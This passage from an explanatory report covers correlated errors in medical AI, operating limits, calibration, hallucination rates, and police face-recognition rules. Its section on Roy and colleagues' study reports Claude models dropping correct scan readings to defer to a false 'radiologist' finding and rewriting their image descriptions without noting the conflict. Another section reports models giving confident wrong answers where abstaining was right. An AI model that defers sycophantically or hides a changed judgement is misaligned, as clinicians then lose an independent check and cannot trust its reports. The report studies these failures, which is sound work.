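where *r* is the average correlation between two programs' failures. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If *M* equally accurate programs fail independently, the share of them that fail on a case has a variance of *v*/*M*, where *v* is the variance for one program. With a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*M* − 1)*r*. The effective size is the number of independent programs that would have this larger variance.

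The effective size is *M* when the programs' failures are unrelated (*r* = 0) and 1 when all the programs fail on exactly the same cases (*r* = 1). As the group grows, the effective size approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred programs are worth less than two independent ones.

Choi and colleagues used this formula to estimate, as noted earlier, that four programs with different encoders were worth 1.56 to 2.92 independent ones. The lower figure (for polyps) corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.52, and the higher one (for the optic disc) to about 0.12. They also ran 1,400 trials in which they selected four accurate programs from different encoder families, as a careful buyer might, and tested them on other images. The effective size was below two in 65% of these trials.

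But the number of joint misses, meaning patients whom every program in the group misses, is a better basis for a hospital's decision than effective size, which does not show how many mistakes a group will catch. Choi and colleagues caution that effective size matches the variance of a group of independent programs and is not a literal count of them. In the running example, the failures of two programs with the same weak spot have a correlation of only 0.13, which gives an effective size of 1.8. That is close to the value of 2 for two independent programs, yet the number of patients both programs miss is more than twice as high as it would be if they were independent.

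### Comparing a clinician's errors with a program's

The same calculation works for a person and a program. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that a hospital audit both on the same cases before it adopts an LLM. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the LLM's answer. The hospital then gives a fixed version of the LLM the same information and scores both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 invented cases:

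| | LLM right | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the LLM in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, or about 7 cases. Both are actually wrong in 15 cases, 2.1 times as many.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject an LLM if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence. This limit would be very hard to apply. They calculate that a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. The limit is also stricter than it needs to be, because hard cases make some overlap almost inevitable. In the example, the LLM is still right in about 80 of the 95 cases the clinicians get wrong. That is 84%, give or take about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough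 to be useful. They also recommend a separate, tighter limit for errors that could seriously harm a patient, which makes more sense.

However, clinicians would not accept all 80 corrections. If they responded to the LLM as Chanda's physicians responded to CORA, they would correct about 51 of these errors but give up about 21 of the 60 answers that only they had right. Their errors would fall from 95 to about 65. If they always knew which answer to believe, only the 15 errors they share with the LLM would remain. The hospital therefore needs the over-reliance and under-reliance rates as well as the audit.

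It is unclear how much clinicians' and LLMs' errors overlap in practice. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 vignettes, in which LLMs' errors were more similar to each other than to physicians' errors. This suggests that a physician would often be a better check on an LLM than a second LLM would. But Amoei and colleagues also cite mammogram research in which AI had difficulty with the same cancers as radiologists. They know of no hospital that has published an audit of this overlap in its own cases.

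### When the second reader has seen the first answer

An audit of separate answers can overstate what the pair will achieve, because in daily work the second reader often sees the first answer. The pathology experts described earlier moved 44% of the way from their own estimate towards the AI's. Suppose an expert's errors and the AI's are equally large and unrelated at first. If she moves a share *w* of the way towards the AI, the correlation between their errors becomes

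*w* / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²),

which is 0.62 when *w* is 0.44. Her final estimate may well be better than her first, since it combines two sources of information. But if it is now close to the AI's, that is not a second confirmation, because she has already used the AI's estimate to reach it.

Ghanem (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that write and check software in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. He proposes a test that would also suit a doctor who checks reports drafted by an LLM. The tester compares how often the checker misses the program's own mistakes with how often the checker misses mistakes planted by someone else. If a doctor overlooks 30% of the LLM's mistakes but only 15% of equally serious planted ones, her errors are correlated with the LLM's.

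An AI reviewer can lose its independence in the same way. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which an LLM and a clinician each listed possible diagnoses. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the LLM listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first.

In August 2026, Roy and colleagues tested directly whether AI agents would abandon a correct reading of a medical image. They gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about scans and recorded each model's answer. They then introduced a false finding that contradicted the right answer, either as the output of an image-analysis tool that the model could call or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only the questions that a model had first answered correctly:

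| Model | Correct at first | Changed to wrong after the tool's finding | Changed to wrong after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Opus 5, the most advanced of the four, resisted the tool almost completely but gave way to the radiologist in 10 of 13 cases. It was mostly ignoring the tool, giving the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so its resistance was not a sign of good judgement. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, so the tool could not have misled it in the other 7.

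The word "radiologist" may not have made the difference. The tool's finding arrived as structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's arrived as ordinary text in the user's message, and models may give more weight to anything a user tells them. The sample is also tiny, at 13 questions instead of the 251 that Roy and colleagues had planned, but a gap of 1 to 10 on the same questions is unlikely to be chance.

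An LLM may be sensible to defer to a radiologist, who will often read a scan better than it does. But its agreement then adds no evidence, and its written explanation can make this hard to notice. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as having "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". After reading the false finding, it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image. The models almost never mentioned that the new finding conflicted with what they had seen. A hospital that wants an LLM's second opinion should therefore give it the image and the patient's history without the first reader's conclusion, then compare the answers.

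### Showing disagreement instead of a consensus

If agreement between programs can mean so little, it may be more useful to show doctors where programs disagree. *A new paradigm for medical AI* (Karolinska Institutet, 2026) describes MEDLEY, a proposal by Farhad Abtahi and colleagues to run many different models on each case and keep their conflicting answers instead of merging them. Doctors would also see what data each model had learned from. To avoid overwhelming them, the standard screen would show only the consensus and how uncertain it was. Doctors could open the minority opinions when a case seemed complex.

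Abtahi's team built a demonstration with over 30 LLMs. The models' agreement on synthetic cases ranged from about 48% for complex conditions to over 90% for well-known ones, and tended to be lower for rare or regional diseases. In one case, a model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean suggested a genetic condition that every other model had missed.

That example shows why minority opinions are worth keeping, but not how often a doctor should follow one. With 30 models, many lone suggestions will be wrong, and a doctor who investigates them all will order a lot of unnecessary tests. The demonstration did not measure this, and Abtahi says the approach still needs studies with clinicians.

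Abtahi also argues, correctly, that agreement among independent models is meaningful evidence, but LLMs may be far from independent. If their failures were as closely correlated as those of the strongest models on the Polish medical exam, 30 LLMs would provide only about as much evidence as two independent models. The models in the demonstration were more varied, so their failures may have been less correlated.

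Radiologists also can't detect a shared weak spot by looking at where two programs disagree. In the running example, two programs with the same weak spot and unrelated false alarms would disagree on about 960 of the 10,000 X-rays. About 31 of these would show a collapsed lung, and a radiologist who looked at all 960 could find most of the 31. Both programs would miss about four other patients with a collapsed lung, whose X-rays would be among those on which the programs agreed.

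## Turning test results into limits on trust

Operating limits are the written conditions under which staff may rely on a program's output. They specify which patients and inputs staff may use the program for, which outputs they may act on, and what to do in every other case. An instruction such as "94.9% accurate; use clinical judgement" specifies none of this, so a night doctor with a flagged X-ray has to work out how far to trust the flag.

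### Deriving rules for the X-ray program

The collapsed-lung program finds 97% of collapses in patients with a chest drain but only 73% in patients without one, a gap that came to light when the hospital reviewed its test cases. To turn this into rules, the hospital also has to count the healthy patients in each group. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 X-rays show a drain. Of these patients, 140 have a collapsed lung. The other 260 do not, because the lung has re-expanded or because the drain is there to remove fluid. If the program raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients in both groups, the results are:

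| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total | Output is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, flagged | 136 | 13 | 149 | 91% |
| Drain, cleared | 4 | 247 | 251 | 98.4% |
| No drain, flagged | 44 | 477 | 521 | 8% |
| No drain, cleared | 16 | 9,063 | 9,079 | 99.8% |

Over the whole test, 27% of flags were right, but that figure is too low for X-rays with a drain and too high for those without one. With a drain, a flag is nearly always right but adds little, because doctors already know about the collapse. Without a drain, about one flag in twelve is right, which is enough to justify a prompt reading by a radiologist but not treatment based on the flag alone.

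The 99.8% in the last row is easy to misread because it is high mainly due to the rarity of collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. A program that cleared all of these patients would be right 99.4% of the time. When the program clears a routine patient's X-ray, the chance of a collapsed lung falls from 1 in 160 to 1 in 567, so the X-ray can reasonably stay in its normal place in the queue.

The risk is different for a young man with sudden chest pain whose doctor puts the chance of a collapsed lung at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The program clears 26.7% of untreated collapsed lungs and 95% of healthy chests, so a cleared X-ray multiplies the odds by 0.267/0.95, or 0.28. His risk is still 6.6%, about 1 in 15, which is far too high to send him home. The rule for cleared X-rays therefore needs a second part stating that they do not rule out a collapsed lung in anyone whose symptoms suggest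 one.

### How the costs of errors move the rules

Whether an output justifies an action depends on the harm each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *M* the harm of failing to act on a sick patient, and *F* the harm of acting on a healthy one. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

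Inserting a drain into a healthy chest can injure the lung. If the hospital considers a missed collapse four times as harmful as an unnecessary drain, a doctor should insert a drain only when *p* is above 1/5, or 20%. When the program flags an X-ray that shows no drain, *p* is 8%. That flag would justify inserting a drain only if a missed collapse were at least 11 times as harmful as an unnecessary drain.

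A radiologist's reading takes about two minutes and cannot hurt anyone, so *F* is much smaller and the threshold falls. Of the cleared X-rays without a drain, 9,063 come from healthy patients and 16 from sick ones. Reading them all is worthwhile if a miss is at least 566 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. This would take about 303 hours, or 19 hours for each collapse found.

For cleared X-rays with a drain, the break-even is only 62, even though the program is better at finding collapsed lungs in this group. More than a third of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, so even with a low miss rate, a larger share of the cleared patients are sick. But a miss may do less harm here, since these patients are already being treated and the main danger is that a doctor removes the drain too early. The hospital should therefore set *M* separately for each group.

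Lowering the program's alarm threshold for patients without a drain may require fewer extra readings for each additional patient found. Suppose this raised the number of collapses found from 44 to 54 and the number of false alarms from 477 to 1,431. Radiologists would find ten more patients with 954 extra readings, or about 95 per additional patient instead of 566. The hospital would need to confirm these figures on new patients.

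The break-evens are also less precise than they look. The test included only 60 untreated collapses, so the program's true sensitivity for them could be as low as 62%. In that case, about 23 patients with a collapse would be among the cleared, and the break-even would fall from 566 to about 400. A hospital that considered a miss as bad as 450 readings would leave these X-rays in the queue if the break-even were 566, but read them all if it were 400. Until the hospital has more cases, it is safer to base the rule on the lower break-even.

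### Conditions that staff can check

A drain makes a good condition for a limit because a doctor can see it before looking at the program's output. The size of the collapse may matter just as much, but nobody knows it before the diagnosis, so a rule like "do not rely on the program for small collapses" would be useless. The same problem arises with a group of X-rays in Bissoto's study for which sensitivity was low, because the researchers could not identify a feature common to the group. If a weak spot has no visible sign, the hospital has to limit reliance on the program for a wider group of cases that contains it.

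Limits can also include conditions on the input. If the hospital tested the program only on X-rays of standing patients, the limits should exclude X-rays of patients lying down until the hospital has tested those too. Software can check some conditions, such as the patient's age, the type of machine and the program version. If nobody can tell whether a case meets a condition, staff should treat the case as outside the limits.

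The instruction for cases outside the limits must be something staff can do. "Ask a radiologist" is not much help at a hospital with no radiologist at night. "Send the X-ray to the on-call service and keep the patient until it replies" would work, provided that the hospital pays for such a service. (Whether users obey written limits depends largely on how the hospital arranges their work.)

### Whether the program can mark its own limits

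The hospital would need fewer rules if the program could show which of its outputs were doubtful. Most classifiers calculate a probability for each possible answer, but the screen often shows only the most probable one. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of a bone marrow cell to which a classifier assigns a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being an immature B cell. The number of plasma cells helps doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A doctor who sees only "plasma cell" doesn't learn that the classifier rated the two answers almost equally likely.

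#### Calibration

Showing the probability helps only if it is accurate. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. For every level of confidence *c*, a perfectly calibrated program satisfies

P(answer is right | stated confidence is *c*) = *c*,

so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure how far a program is from this, testers sort *n* answers into bins with similar confidence and calculate

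calibration error = sum over bins of (*n*b / *n*) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|,

where *n*b is the number of answers in a bin.

Calibration describes an average over all cases with the same stated confidence, and a subgroup can differ greatly from that average. Suppose the collapsed-lung program gives a 27% probability of a collapse for every X-ray it flags. Since 180 of the 670 flagged patients have a collapsed lung, its calibration error is almost zero. But the correct probability is 91% for patients with a drain and 8% for patients without. When testers calculate the error separately for the two groups, it averages 29 percentage points.

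A change of population can have the same effect. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, flags with a stated probability of 27% would be right only 8% of the time. A program calibrated on a developer's test set in which half the patients were sick would give a probability of about 95% to flags that are right 27% of the time at this hospital. The hospital can correct these probabilities by recalibrating the program on its own patients, but it has to recalibrate separately for each group that matters.

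A program can also be well calibrated without being useful. One that gave every patient at this hospital a 2% chance of a collapsed lung would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help doctors tell which patients have one.

#### Abstention

Abstention means that a program declines to answer and passes the case to a person. In the simplest version, it answers only when its confidence is at least some threshold *t*. Two numbers describe the result:

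coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective error = wrong answers / cases answered

Raising *t* lowers the coverage and usually the selective error. If a hospital chooses *t* on one set of patients and measures the selective error on another, it can expect about the same error on future patients from the same population, within the confidence interval. This does not hold for each kind of patient. Here is what might happen if the collapsed-lung program declined the 1,000 X-rays it was least sure about:

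| | Answers every X-ray | Declines 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 510 | 202 |
| Selective error | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Missed collapses with a drain | 4 | 1 |
| Missed collapses without a drain | 16 | 11 |

Abstention more than halves the selective error in this invented example but leaves most of the weak spot. A program that uses chest drains as a shortcut will often be confident that a patient without one is healthy. Its confidence is based on the same misleading feature as its wrong answer, so it gives no warning of the error. The selective error could also rise in a hospital where fewer patients have drains.

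Gitau calls abstention on unusual cells honest and clinically responsible, which is a good reason to want it in a program. But abstention works best for cases where the program's output is uncertain. Rules about recognizable groups, such as patients without a drain, are still necessary for mistakes the program makes with high confidence.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee. Instead of one answer, the program gives a list of answers that is long enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It works like this:

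1. The hospital collects *n* cases with known answers that played no part in the program's training.
2. For each case it calculates a score, *s* = 1 − the probability that the program assigned to the right answer.
3. It chooses the error rate α that it can tolerate and arranges the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off *q* is the score in position *k*, where *k* is (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
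4. For each new patient, the program lists every answer to which it assigns a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

The guarantee is that

P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the *n* earlier ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest *k* is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even if the program is bad or poorly calibrated, although a bad program will produce long lists.

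With 99 cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.7, the program lists every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For the bone marrow cell in Gitau's example, it would list both types, and an expert would have to decide. For a cell with probabilities of 85% and 15%, it would list only the more likely type.

But this guarantee, too, is an average over all patients. Since 98% of the X-rays show no collapsed lung, a program that always listed only "no collapse" would satisfy a 98% guarantee while missing every collapsed lung. A hospital can avoid this by using only patients with collapsed lungs to choose the cut-off. Even then, a 90% guarantee could be an average of 97% for patients with a drain and 73% for patients without, as in the running example. If the hospital then used the program in an emergency department where patients had no drains, the actual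 rate would be 73%.

The remedy is a separate cut-off for untreated collapses, but there are only 60 of them. That is enough for a 95% guarantee, with *k* at 58, but not for 99%, because *k* would be 61, more than the number of cases, and the program would have to list both answers for everyone. The 95% is also an average over the sets of 60 patients the hospital might have collected. For the set it has, there is about a 5% chance that the true figure is below 90%. A separate cut-off will also produce more false alarms, and it protects only a group that somebody has already identified.

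### How readily LLMs decline to answer

An LLM can state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but it generates "90% sure" the same way it generates the rest of the answer. A hospital has to compare such statements with actual results before relying on them. Hospitals have good reason to expect overconfidence. Gitau cites research in which image classifiers often gave high probabilities to wrong answers, and some LLMs in McCoy's study tended to give strong answers where a cautious one was right.

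LLMs differ enormously in how readily they admit that they do not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 questions that have no answer options to choose from, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions cover facts from business, law, health, science and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as

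wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

Of the questions a model could not answer correctly, this rate is the share on which it gave a wrong answer anyway. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

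Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest and the second to 59%. Ignoring partly right answers, about 3% of the answers the first model gives will be wrong, compared with 28% for the second. A user who did well by accepting the first model's answers would be misled much more often by accepting the second's.

Higher accuracy does not make a model more likely to abstain when it lacks the right answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the test, at 68%, but its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it could not answer correctly. Caution can also limit a model's net score. Argon's low rate did not put it among the three models with the best net scores, which implies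 that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Carbon, which had the best net score, answered about 59% correctly.

The rate can also change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate, although part of the increase may come from a revision of the test in October. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its successors had far lower rates.

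A developer's own figure may measure something different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis. Before using a developer's figure, a hospital should find out what questions the developer used and which answers it counted in the denominator.

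None of these tests involved patients, so a model that rarely guesses on general facts may still guess about X-rays. A hospital can measure how often an LLM guesses on medical questions by including some that nobody could answer, such as a question about a missing scan, and counting how often the LLM gives a diagnosis anyway. It should repeat this for each program it considers, and for each new version.

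### Limits built into a product

Some products enforce their limits in software. UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, according to the consultancy Innolitics. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app replies with dosing instructions.

According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician sets the app's insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood sugar targets and dose adjustment rule for each patient. The clinician also decides what should happen when blood sugar is too high or too low but not an emergency. The app is available only on prescription, and patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. An LLM conducts the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The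 FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The same readings and settings therefore always lead to the same dose.

This is a good way to use a program whose errors are hard to predict. Even if the LLM explains something badly, the clinician's rule still determines the dose. But if a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the algorithm will apply the rule to the wrong number. The clinician's maximum limits the harm such an error could do but doesn't prevent the error. A clinic testing such an app should therefore check how accurately it records what patients say, as well as whether it calculates doses correctly.

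The evidence behind the clearance was also limited. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc qualified because it was similar enough to an existing insulin product, and its developer supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* traces the product to a randomized Stanford trial, published in 2023, of a voice-based program for managing insulin. That trial supports the general approach but is weaker evidence about the current version.

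Advertising can make a program's limits seem wider than they are. UpDoc (2026) describes its product as a platform that adjusts medications, arranges laboratory tests and coordinates care, but the FDA's indications cover insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinic should base its limits on those indications and treat every other use as untested.

Another app, MODI, leaves the clinician less to decide. It recommends insulin doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes, and the FDA cleared it in September 2026. According to the developer's announcement, *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026), clinicians need not configure the initial settings or approve each change. This saves time, but a clinic that prescribes MODI depends more on the limits the developer chose and has more reason to ask for evidence on patients like its own.

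### What narrow limits cost

One objection to cautious limits is that they deprive patients of a program's benefits. Without an app, diabetes patients often go months without a dose adjustment. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, told DHInsights that small, regular dose changes let patients keep progressing instead of waiting for the next appointment. Although he has a commercial interest, he is right that waiting has a real downside for patients.

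Requiring a doctor to approve everything is not automatically safer. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

The objection is a good argument against limits broader than the evidence requires. If a hospital banned the collapsed-lung program for all patients without a drain because it misses 27% of their collapses, the hospital would also lose prompt warnings about the other 73%. The test results justify a narrower rule, under which staff may use a flag to speed up a reading but may not dismiss a suspected collapse because the program cleared the X-ray.

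Hospitals should compare a program with the care patients would otherwise receive. Suppose the only alternative at night is a junior doctor who finds 60% of untreated collapses. Banning a program that finds 73% could do more harm than allowing it. But the hospital would first have to check whether the doctor misses more collapses when she knows the program has cleared an X-ray. If she does, she should record her own reading before she sees the program's output.

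Gupta recommends widening a program's role only after testing and auditing it on local patients. The hospital can decide in advance what result would be good enough. Suppose the hospital would accept a remaining risk of up to 3% for the young man with a 20% chance of a collapsed lung, if he could return the next day. With a specificity of 95%, the program would need a sensitivity of about 90% for patients without a drain. A negative result would then lower his risk to 2.6%.

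The whole confidence interval should lie above that level. If the program found 95% of untreated collapses, the hospital would need about 73 cases to be confident that the true figure was at least 90%. At the current rate, collecting that many would take about 12,000 X-rays. The present version found only 44 of 60, so it almost certainly won't qualify even with more cases, though an improved version might.

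The hospital can still collect this evidence under narrow limits by running the program on patients outside them, while staff treat those patients as usual without seeing its output. If the results are good, the hospital can add one group or one use at a time, starting where a mistake would be easy to notice and correct. A few months without complaints are not enough to justify wider limits, because staff may never hear about the patients the program missed.

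### A model document

The limits for the collapsed-lung program fit on one page. Each permission in this version follows from the hospital's own results, which appear beside the rules so that new staff can see the reasons for them.

| Item | Operating limits |
|---|---|
| Program | Collapsed-lung detector, version 3.0, alarm threshold 0.5. These limits do not apply to any other version or threshold. |
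| Purpose | To decide which chest X-rays a radiologist reads first. The program does not replace a reading. |
| Permitted patients | Adults X-rayed standing, on a fixed machine. |
| Excluded patients | Children, and anyone X-rayed lying down or on a portable machine. The hospital has not tested the program on them. |
| Before using the output | Check whether the patient has a chest drain and whether the symptoms suggest a collapsed lung. If either is unclear, follow the last instruction in this table. |
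| Flagged, no drain | A radiologist reads the X-ray within 30 minutes. Do not insert a drain because of the flag alone. About 11 in 12 of these flags are false alarms. |
| Cleared, no drain, no suspicion | The X-ray stays in the ordinary queue. About 1 in 570 of these patients has a collapsed lung. |
| Cleared, no drain, collapse suspected | Ignore the output. A radiologist reads the X-ray before the patient goes home. The program misses about 27% of untreated collapses, and possibly as many as 38%. |
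| Flagged, drain present | The lung is probably still collapsed (91%). Continue treatment and wait for the radiologist's reading. |
| Cleared, drain present | Do not remove the drain because of this output. About 1 in 63 of these patients still has a collapsed lung. |
| Evidence | Silent test on 10,000 X-rays, including 140 collapsed lungs with a drain and 60 without. |
| Condition for wider use | A sensitivity of at least 90% for untreated collapses, at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, on new local patients. |
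| No output, or a case outside these limits | Treat the X-ray as unread. Send it to the on-call radiologist and keep the patient until the reading arrives. |

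## Arranging the work so that users keep to the limits

The one page of limits for the collapsed-lung program is useful only if a busy doctor follows it in the middle of the night. Police forces have set similar written limits on face recognition, and officers have repeatedly ignored them.

### The rule that a face match is only a lead

Police face recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database and returns the people who look most similar. Police policies commonly treat the result as a lead, so officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, the International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more". Detroit's September 2019 policy states that a result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION".

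Four months later, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match. In 2023 they did the same to Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the photo was not pregnant. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, which has sued police over these arrests, named 14 such people across the United States in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. By September the count was at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

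These are only the cases that became public, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many arrests followed a match. A press investigation from January 2025 gives a better idea of how often officers skip the extra evidence. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports that, of 23 departments with detailed records of their searches, 15 had arrested people on a match with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Many of those people may have been guilty, but a lead-only rule forbids such arrests.

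Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, requires further investigation before a facial recognition match can justify an arrest. Detective Ryan Kilmer searched for the face of a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque there in August 2024, and the software produced a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, Kilmer stated in his sworn complaint that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and that it matched the video. Osorio spent two weeks in custody. Prosecutors later dropped the charges because he had been at work in Nebraska at the time.

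In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether Osorio's account is correct.

A case in North Dakota suggests that a department's habits can matter more than the software. Police in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo both had a match between a bank fraud suspect and Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while a Fargo detective used it to get a warrant. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed the charges. Fargo has acknowledged errors in the investigation.

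#### Why a second look at the photograph is not enough

Officers often check a match by comparing the two faces themselves or showing the photograph to a witness, but neither check is independent of the software. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a Florida system with about 40 million photographs. If its software wrongly matched one stranger in a million to the suspect, a search would produce about 40 false candidates. All of them would look like the suspect, so an officer or witness could easily make the same mistake. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to witnesses who picked the software's candidate from a set of photographs.

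The similarity score on the screen can add to users' over-trust. Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the crime, had a score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. A former security guard at a Reno casino testified that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

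Even a correct facial recognition match can lead police to the wrong person. In Jacksonville, a sex offender used another man's Facebook photographs on a dating app. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, and police arrested him. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) puts his costs at $45,000. Comparing faces could not have revealed the mistake, but police could have found it by checking where he had been or who controlled the account.

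#### Blocking the next step

Some officers may not know the rule. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes a November 2026 report by the British police inspectorate, which found that some investigators did not realize a match needed further enquiries. According to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, the inspectors also found that forces were not recording how they used the technology. Without records, a supervisor cannot tell who is breaking the rule.

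Detroit already had a clear rule that officers should treat a face match as a lead. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, they also may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a witness who picked the same person from a set of photographs. The new rule is easier to enforce because a supervisor can check each request for other evidence before it reaches a judge.

The ACLU's two lists and the other cases described here include no wrongful arrest in Detroit after the settlement. But OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, and that drop alone would prevent most errors. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* describes a year with only nine searches, one of which produced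 a lead. The police may therefore also have missed some useful leads because of the stricter rules.

A hospital can also block steps that would break the limits. Under the limits for the collapsed-lung program, staff may not rely on its negative result to send home a patient with suspicious symptoms. The discharge form could require a radiologist's reading of the X-ray for these patients, so that a doctor in a hurry cannot skip it.

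### Warnings beside the output

An on-screen warning is easier to add than a new approval step, and it can reach the doctor at the moment of decision. In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, so the same team tested whether warnings would help.

In results from June 2026, 72 physicians with training in LLMs each worked through six vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw two cues:

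- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right.
- A rating for the recommendation in front of them, as a number and a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of the ratings from three LLMs of different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with errors, they scored about 15 points higher on those. In the earlier trial, errors in half the vignettes lowered the overall score by 14 points, so the cues might have prevented around half of the harm from errors. This comparison is very rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

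The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, because a program's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show which of its answers to doubt.

The ratings may also help less in practice. The researchers wrote the errors in the advice, so the three LLMs that rated it had no particular tendency to make the same ones. But leading LLMs often fail on the same questions, so the raters are more likely to share ChatGPT's own errors. All three could then give a wrong recommendation a green light, and the doctor would have more reason to accept it than with no light at all.

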